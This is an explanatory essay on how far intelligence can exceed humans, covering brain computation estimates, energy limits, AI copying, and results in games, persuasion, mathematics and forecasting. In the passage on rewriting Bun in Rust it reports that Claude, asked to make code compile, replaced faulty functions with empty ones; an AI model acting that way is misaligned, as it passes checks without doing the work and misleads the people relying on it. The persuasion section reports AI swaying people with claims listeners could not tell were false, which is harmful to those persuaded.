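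With the second harness and the most reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. The typical player was therefore not learning these games as quickly as possible, which counts against the claim that human intelligence is close to its optimum. But the test doesn't count Astra's earlier training, which may have included many similar games, or the time it spends thinking between moves. The players also had no notepad. ARC Prize stresses too that, unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

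### People compared with an ideal learner

If a machine learns more than people do from the same data, that shows people fall short of the limit of learning, but not by how much. To measure the gap, researchers have to calculate what a perfect learner would conclude from the same evidence. Solomonoff induction, the most general description of a perfect learner, is impossible to compute, so psychologists use small tasks where they can work out the ideal conclusion with probability theory.

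People do remarkably well on some of these tasks. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both together. If a person's judgements are typically wrong by 1 millimetre by sight and 2 millimetres by touch, the best way to combine them is to give sight 80% of the weight, which reduces the typical error to about 0.9 millimetres. When the researchers made the picture blurrier, people relied more on touch, by almost exactly the right amount.

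Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum found something similar for everyday predictions in 2006. They asked people, for example, how long a man of a given age would live, or how much a film would earn in total given its earnings so far. The typical answers were close to those of an ideal learner who knew the real statistics. But these answers were group averages, and in 2008 Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that a group can get close to the ideal answer even if each member remembers only a few cases.

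People do much worse with some simple evidence. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue chips and the other with 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight reds and four blues. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag. The correct answer is about 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so with four more reds than blues, the odds are (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1.

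Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as a single observation should change them. Some of the shortfall may arise because people find it hard to turn a belief into a number, or because they doubt that the draws were random.

In a 2003 paper, Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore measured how faint a word could be before people failed to read it, and compared this with an ideal reader who recognizes the whole word as a single pattern. People could read a word only if they could make out its letters separately. Their efficiency was inversely proportional to the word's length, so they were about a fifth as efficient with a five-letter word as with a single letter. Lack of practice can't explain this, because it was true of even the most common words, and an adult may have read a billion letters.

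People are also poor at choosing what to learn about. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a very simple game with a robot and a princess. The players sensibly assumed that the princess was the goal, as she usually is, and went straight to her. That ended the game, so they missed the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

Young children explore more freely, though not very efficiently. Gwern notes that they may watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, he spent weeks making Mario jump into a pit because he liked the sound. An ideal learner would have moved on once it had nothing more to learn from doing this.

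People can learn language from tens of thousands of times less text than a frontier model and still miss much of what they could infer from their evidence. Psychologists have mostly measured shortfalls of a factor of two to five, on tasks simple enough to calculate the right answer. Learning a language or a science involves thousands of such judgements, as well as choices about what to study next, so the losses could be far greater. Nobody has worked out how little experience a perfect learner would need for either.

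## How much faster and cheaper than a brain computation can get

To see how far a machine could outdo people by thinking faster, using less energy, or running many copies of itself, we need to know roughly how much computation a brain does.

### How much computation would match a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software.

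The *mechanistic method* adds up the computation needed to reproduce what neurons do. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes (electrical pulses) per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high ones give 10^17. He thinks learning and the brain's other chemical signals would probably fit within the same range.

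The *functional method* starts with a part of the brain whose work a program can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales the program's computation up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

The *limit method* uses the brain's energy supply to calculate the most computation the brain could be doing. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, that this is like using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found the method a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes.

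The *communication method* looks at how much information the parts of the brain send one another, but Carlsmith only outlines it.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a better method might need far less.

Neuroscience is a weak foundation for any such number. Carlsmith notes that the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and that biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even so, when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 two researchers tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor. They could observe every part of it but still failed to work out how it processed information.

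Later work has not settled how much computation the brain does. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. That could mean the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate, or that much of a neuron's complexity contributes little to thinking.

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the "training run" of a human upbringing takes about 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's full range of rates gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The AI developer Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), estimates 10^23 to 10^25.

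### What physics allows on 20 watts

A bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it leaves only one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for the loss by absorbing heat. The minimum is the Landauer limit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. At that limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

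To compare this with Carlsmith's estimate, we need to know how many erasures a FLOP takes. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, suggests about ten for low-precision arithmetic. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits, plus a few in the intermediate steps. At ten erasures per FLOP, 20 watts could support 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 670,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Across his range, the brain would be between 6,700 and 67 million times below the limit.

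This seems to contradict Ma and Guo's estimate that the brain is 79% efficient, but they counted something different. Their limit of 2.37 watts corresponds to about 8 × 10^20 erasures per second, or 800,000 for each FLOP in Carlsmith's estimate. The brain could use little energy for each physical event but need an enormous number of events for each useful step.

The physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, he mentions cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. David Wolpert, who proved the "no free lunch" theorems, leans the other way. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, he says the brain's high energy use is a reason to presume that evolution made it very efficient.

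### Cannell's case that the brain is near practical limits

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, because it has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre after a signal. Cannell replies that nobody can build a useful computer that works at the Landauer limit. He thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of what a conventional computer of its size could achieve.

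The first is reliability. Heat can flip a bit at random, and if the bit is held in place by an energy *E*, the chance of an error is about e^(−*E*/*kT*). At the Landauer limit this is one half, so the bit is useless. An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules. At body temperature, 0.1 eV gives errors about 2% of the time. Using 1 eV reduces this to about once in 2 × 10^16, but that is 54 times the Landauer limit.

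A synapse in effect multiplies a signal by the strength of the connection, using a flow of charged particles. The flow varies randomly, so a precise result requires many particles. Cannell calculates that 8-bit precision takes roughly 65,000, at about 0.1 eV each. That is about 10^−15 joules per multiplication, or 0.1 to 1 watt for a whole brain.

The last part is wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and counts 1 eV of energy each time a bit passes from one tile to the next. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibre, carrying perhaps ten bits per second, so the wiring needs 1.6 watts. Adding the energy for arithmetic brings the minimum to about 2 watts, a tenth of what the brain uses.

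### The replies to Cannell

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the blogger DaemonicSigil objects to all three parts. A computer needs a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably, but it can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could also do the 8-bit multiplication with as little as 0.32 eV, because it need not copy the synapse's noisy method. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

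Cannell answers that ordinary computers, like brains, lose all of a bit's energy when they erase it. Recovering that energy would take a *reversible computer*, which avoids erasing information, and hardly anyone is trying to build one. He also says that a real digital multiplier needs thousands of switches connected by wires, that optical connections are too bulky for a chip, and that superconductors are impractical. Wolpert partly supports him, saying that physicists mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

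The wiring argument fared worst. Cannell helped fund a prize for the best technical contributions to the debate, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes the winning entries. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the tile model altogether. If the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the rest of the wire rises with it almost instantly. Bits don't hop from tile to tile, so there is no reason to count energy for each hop.

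Another entry tested the idea on a real cable. Over 100 metres, a particular coaxial cable turns 0.906 watts of a 1-watt signal into heat. In standard theory, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). Cannell's theoretical minimum was about 10 femtojoules. A coaxial cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip, and no receiver could quite reach the theoretical capacity, but the gap is more than a hundredfold and the minimum was supposed to be general.

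The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and called the tile model "likely invalid". He judged the entries as a layman, so his verdict is weaker evidence than the cable.

Cannell accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". With that change, his position is about engineering. A machine that does the brain's work on much less than 20 watts may well be hard to build, but the laws of physics do not forbid it, and his calculation of the minimum energy for wiring was probably wrong.

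### Energy and algorithms are separate questions

Even if every operation in the brain used as little energy as possible, the brain might perform far more operations than it needs, as the simple method of sorting a list does.

Cannell thinks that the brain's algorithms are efficient too, though he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". He points out that he correctly predicted that AI would advance mainly through larger neural networks trained with more computation. He also reasons that if evolution produced efficient components, it probably produced efficient software in the same period. His critics reply that his best example, vision, tells us little about general reasoning, and that people with very similar brains differ greatly in ability. His correct prediction about larger networks also doesn't show how much computation the best possible method would need.

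Energy also limits a data centre less than it limits an animal. A person with a 200-watt brain would have had to find nearly three times as much food for the brain as for the rest of the body at rest, whereas a company can buy more electricity. Forethought estimates that current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so 10^15 FLOP/s would take 100 watts, not counting memory and cooling. The top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, would take 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower. That electricity would cost a dollar an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

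Energy would be a serious obstacle if matching a brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, because a single mind would need 100 megawatts. Carlsmith thinks matching a brain is unlikely to take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. If it takes less, energy mainly limits how many machines a company can afford to run. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* similarly objected that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell has accepted that energy would not hold back the first human-level machines, but he expects it to make up a growing share of their cost.

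### Forethought's 18 orders of magnitude

Forethought estimates the total room for improvement in *effective compute*, a measure that counts software achieving the same result with a tenth of the computation as one order of magnitude of progress. It estimates about 12 orders of magnitude from software and 6 from chips, a combined factor of 10^18. Forethought calls its note rough and says it has limited confidence in the conclusions.

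One of the software figure's two parts compares training a future model with raising a human. Forethought assumed that this model, GPT-6, would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, and so would take 10^29 FLOP to train. A human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP. Forethought argues that if the model's computations were only as useful as a person's, its training would be 10^5 times less efficient than a human upbringing. So 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude depend on the size of a model that nobody had built.

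Actual training runs give a smaller number. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, the largest such estimate published by the end of that year. Newer models may have used more. The table shows the gap in orders of magnitude for Grok 4, GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) and Forethought's assumed model, using the low, central and high estimates of the brain's computation.

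| Training run | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Forethought's assumed GPT-6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

With Grok 4 and the central estimate, the 5 becomes 2.7, and the total for software falls from about 12 to just under 10.

The ratio of the computation used in two training runs measures their relative efficiency only if they produce equally capable minds. If the model is worse than a person at most work, the ratio understates the true gap, because the model would need still more training to catch up, and if the model is better, the ratio overstates it. The method also makes the room for improvement look larger whenever a developer uses more computation. Using ten times as much with the same software would raise the estimate tenfold.

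Forethought allows the remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain itself, a range taken from a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new, and they have to share ideas through speech. Evolution also searched blindly, and some people learn much more than others. These are all good reasons to expect some improvement, but none comes with a measured factor, and the width of the range, from ten thousand to ten billion, reflects how much judgement went into it.

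One item on the list is that the brain has too little training for its size. We can't use the corrected Chinchilla scaling law to fill in the missing number, because the law evidently does not describe brains. By that law, a 54-million-parameter network trained on 1.4 billion tokens would do at least as well as any network trained on a person's words. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, training the small network takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, around two million times less than a human lifetime, which would supply six orders of magnitude by itself. But a network that small can't do most of what an adult can.

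The figure for chips is better supported. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At ten erasures per FLOP, that is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about three million times better than today's 10^13. However, Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that current chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude require a technology that does not yet exist.

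The dispute over Cannell's argument is largely about those four orders of magnitude. If each multiplication needs 10^−15 joules, chips can improve only a hundredfold, which is close to Epoch's figure. If DaemonicSigil is right about what engineers might eventually build, most of the six orders of magnitude are achievable. So a factor of about 100 from better chips is fairly well supported, while the full factor of a million is a physical limit that actual products may never reach.

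Forethought adds that the world could make more chips. It estimates that AI could use 100 times its present share of electricity, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by 3,000. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much computation with no gain in efficiency.

### Speed

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and most fire far less often, whereas a chip's clock ticks billions of times per second. A signal moving at 5 metres per second takes 30 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres through the brain. An electrical signal at half the speed of light covers the same distance in a nanosecond, which is 30 million times as fast.

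Minds built from these parts differ far less in speed than the parts do. Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about ten tokens per second, and language models often write 50 to 100. A model has to finish each token before it starts the next, and each token may take hundreds of billions of operations on parameters that the chips must first fetch from memory.

Memory would be an even bigger problem for a network the size of a brain. With 10^14 parameters of one byte each, it would fill 1,000 chips that hold 100 gigabytes each. If each chip reads 4 terabytes per second, it needs 25 milliseconds to read its share once, which limits the network to about 40 steps per second, not far from the brain's pace. But a chip can use each parameter it fetches for many copies of the network at once. The same hardware can therefore run many minds at roughly human speed much more easily than one mind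 at a thousand times human speed.

Engineers can partly get around this by using a smaller network, or by spreading the network over more chips until the delays between chips become the main limit. Cannell favours a smaller model that runs much faster. He doubts that large gains remain in energy or software, but thinks speed is probably the greatest advantage of digital minds.

Running a mind faster and running more copies of it help with different kinds of work. If a proof takes 1,000 steps of an hour each, and every step depends on the one before, a thousand copies of a mind will still need 1,000 hours, while one mind that is ten times as fast will need 100. If the task is to check 1,000 unrelated proofs, the thousand copies will finish much sooner.

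### Training once and copying

Every person has to learn to read, but a company can train a model once and run it as often as it likes. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and uses about 10^10 to label a picture. Spread over a billion pictures, training takes about 10^10 FLOP per picture, the same as labelling.

Large models have the same advantage. A company that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model over three months must have had computers running at about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If a human-level model needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the same computers could run 64,000 copies of it as soon as training ended. Carlsmith's range gives between 640 and 6.4 million copies. The copies would all start with the same skills and blind spots, so they would not be as varied as the same number of people.

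### A measured example

The programmer Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which makes the project roughly 33 times as fast. If each engineer cost $200,000, the three would have cost only about 3.6 times as much as the project, not counting Sumner's own time. Nobody ran the comparison,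 so both ratios depend on his guess.

He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and monitored it for most of the 11 days. Early on, the copies of Claude undid one another's work by running conflicting commands. Later, when he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. Both times he had to notice the problem and change the instructions.

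The finished version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. It also introduced 19 known bugs that the tests missed, but the team has since fixed them.

Claude wrote 690 million tokens during the project. Spread over 64 copies and 11 days, that averages about 11 tokens per second per copy, almost the same as Cannell's figure for human thought. Fewer than 64 copies were running for much of the time, and they often waited for other programs, so each copy was faster than this while it was writing. Still, most of the gain came from having dozens of copies that could work around the clock.

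The job also suited them unusually well because it divided easily into files, the old code specified what the new code should do, and the tests caught most mistakes within minutes. A team of copies would find it harder to design a new programming language, where the parts depend on one another and it may take years to learn whether a choice was good.

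## How much more intelligence would achieve

Few jobs suit a machine as well as translating Bun did, and better or faster thinking helps with some tasks more than others. For some tasks, someone has proved what the best possible result is. In others, machines already do much better than the best people, and nobody knows how much further they could improve. In still others, chance or missing information decides most of the outcome, so a perfect thinker would do little better than a sensible one.

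When a machine beats people, the reason may be speed, knowledge or extra attempts rather than better thinking. The most informative experiments remove one of these advantages and measure how much of the machine's lead remains.

### Board games

There is a known limit to how well draughts, or checkers, can be played. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. At least one person, Marion Tinsley, had already come so close to perfect play that even a perfect player could not have beaten him often. He lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1992 he played 39 games against Schaeffer's program, winning four, losing two and drawing the rest.

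Chess turned out to have much more room above the best people. Players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached, and recent versions of the program Stockfish have about 3,650 on a widely used list. With a lead of 768 points, Stockfish should score 0.988 per game. Carlsen could expect about 1.2 points from 100 games, or two or three draws and no wins. The figure is rough because the list rates programs mainly by their games against one another, so its scale may not match the human one.

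Chess programs probably have much less room to improve. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play thousands of games against itself. About 88% were draws at one second per move, and about 98% at one minute per move. Organisers of computer tournaments now make programs start from lopsided positions, because otherwise almost every game would be a draw.

Most experts believe that perfect play from the normal starting position also leads to a draw. Suppose a perfect player beat today's best program in 2% of games and drew the others. Its score would be 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of seven rating points. The 2% is a guess, and a perfect player might win more often by steering the program into positions it misjudges. Still, the best programs may be close to perfect play, while the best person is hundreds of points below it.

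Part of the machines' lead in chess comes from speed. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions per second. Better judgement matters too. AlphaZero beat a version of Stockfish that examined about a thousand times as many positions. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team trained a network to choose moves without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people. The network had learned from Stockfish's assessments of millions of games, so it still benefited from earlier calculation.

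In Go, looking ahead mattered more. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's scale, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Without looking ahead, its network was rated 3,055, so its whole lead over the best professionals depended on calculation, although the program used the network to choose which moves to calculate. Current programs are rated on separate scales that can't be compared directly with human ratings, so games with a head start are a better guide. In 2018 the program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then one of the world's strongest players, after giving him two extra stones. Nobody knows how many more stones a perfect player could give.

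A program can be far ahead of people on average and still have serious weaknesses, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by strange intelligence. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for mistakes made by KataGo, a top Go program. Ordinary amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a group of stones with a large ring and then capture the ring. This worked because KataGo didn't notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. Researchers later trained programs to resist the attack, but new attackers found ways to beat them.

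People have learned from the machines, too. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee. Players also tried more new moves, and they improved by more than just memorising the programs' moves. So some of the gap was knowledge that people could learn once they had seen it, as Deutsch would expect.

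Other winning moves may follow no principle that a person could learn. Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some wins take more than 500 moves. A player can look up each move, but nobody has found an explanation that would let a person play the whole sequence unaided.

### Persuasion

Nobody knows what perfect persuasion would look like, so researchers can only compare persuaders with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations from four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

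| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with about 13.9 for the AI.

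The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of factual claims explains much of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Coaching raised the debaters' number by 1.6, or 54%, which implies about 4.6 claims per conversation afterwards. They matched the restricted AI with well under half as many claims, so each claim seems to have had more effect. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can deliver far more information than a person in the same time, but it gives no evidence that the AI's individual arguments were better.

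More information wasn't necessarily more accurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

The AI's lead was larger when money was involved. In the fourth experiment, people chatted by text with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The text format probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they usually work face to face.

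Most of the effect on attitudes was temporary. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. When the researchers made a new request for donations about four and a half months later, they found no remaining difference between the AI and the canvassers. Outside a paid study, an AI would also have to find people willing to argue with it for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the first experiment.

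### Open problems in mathematics

A proof with a gap in it isn't valid, so nobody can win an argument in mathematics by making more claims. But announcements of AI proofs are weak evidence of how good a system is unless someone also counts its failures.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose the problems in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He judged that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It worked without help and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

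GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets have different sums (#1) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Colouring graphs that almost split in two (#74) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
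| Prime factors of sums (#126) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Trees inside dense graphs (#548) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Graphs that avoid a given pattern (#571) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed the first of these in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction if *n* is large enough.

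More attempts clearly helped with the last two conjectures in the table, but they do not explain its results on #74 and #126, which it solved every time. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Another 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

These results are the best evidence so far that a machine can find ideas that people have missed, but they don't show how far ahead it is. The test contains only problems that people had failed to solve, so people would have scored zero at the start. A test of problems that people could solve and machines couldn't would make the machines look worse. GPT-6 Astra could also search 476,000 mathematics papers during the test, more than anyone could read. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. In that case,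 broad knowledge and patience could matter as much as a deep idea.

The number solved by people and machines together had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and attributed to an internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but some groups contain only partial progress and others may cover several problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

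Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from one agent answering one prompt. If OpenAI's own account is right, large numbers of attempts are not the main explanation for the results.

Volunteers have tried the opposite approach with a website, launched in November 2026, that shares out open problems among hundreds of people's AI agents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many of these problems are minor and that some agents proved statements that had been mistranslated into Lean. The total shows what many attempts can achieve on easier problems.

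In a separate test, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. The known proofs were at most 12 pages long, and thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model but using far more computation, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times the cost.

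People may now struggle to use the results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes AI papers that are almost impossible for people to follow. In one case, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof is probably a correct solution. But if a proof is valuable for the ideas it gives other mathematicians, a correct proof that nobody understands achieves much less than one they can learn from.

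The same article reports that OpenAI has claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast a program can solve certain hard problems. OpenAI has released the argument for experts to examine. If it is right, a limit that most computer scientists expected to hold for every mind and machine doesn't exist. A method that breaks the limit in theory could still be too slow to use, as Levin search is.

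### Forecasting and chance

Even an almost perfect poker player loses when the cards are bad enough. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for one two-player version of the game so close to perfect that a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to detect its weaknesses.

Forecasters face the same problem. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance and that nobody can find out more. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores, on average,

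0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Someone who says 60% scores 0.22. Perfect judgement improves the score by only 0.01, because chance accounts for the rest.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, on a large set of questions. Lower scores were better, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Superforecasters scored about 0.081, and the best language model scored about 0.101. The institute estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, but newer models may well have closed the gap already. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, ahead of most of the people who entered.

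Even if a machine overtook the superforecasters, we wouldn't know how much further it could go. If every question were as uncertain as an event with a 9% chance, a perfect forecaster would score 0.082, and the superforecasters would already be at the limit. If facts available today could settle most of the questions, a perfect forecaster would score close to zero. The best possible score is probably somewhere in between, and it varies with the subject. A mind that read every company's accounts might predict bankruptcies much better than people do, but next year's earthquakes no better.

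A program can update thousands of forecasts whenever a relevant report appears, while a person who follows the news can update a few dozen a day. In a forecasting tournament that rewards early updates, this alone could raise the program's ranking, even if its judgement were no better than a person's.

### The weather

The best-studied limit on prediction is in weather forecasting. Small errors in measurements of today's weather grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the season. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that more accurate measurements might extend forecasts only up to a limit, because errors grow faster in small features of the weather than in large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, two days to reach the medium-sized ones from those half their size, one day for the step before that,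 and so on. The error would then reach the largest systems within eight days (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …), however small it was at first.

The limit on predicting day-to-day weather outside the tropics is usually estimated at about two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. That would be useful, but it is a small gain for such a large reduction in error.

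AI has made forecasting much faster but hasn't solved this problem. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip, while traditional programs need hours on a supercomputer. It was also more accurate than the leading European system on 97% of the measures tested, though its gain in accuracy was much smaller than its gain in speed.

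A 2025 experiment suggested that the two-week limit might be wrong. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions that GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, used in its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched what happened afterwards. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

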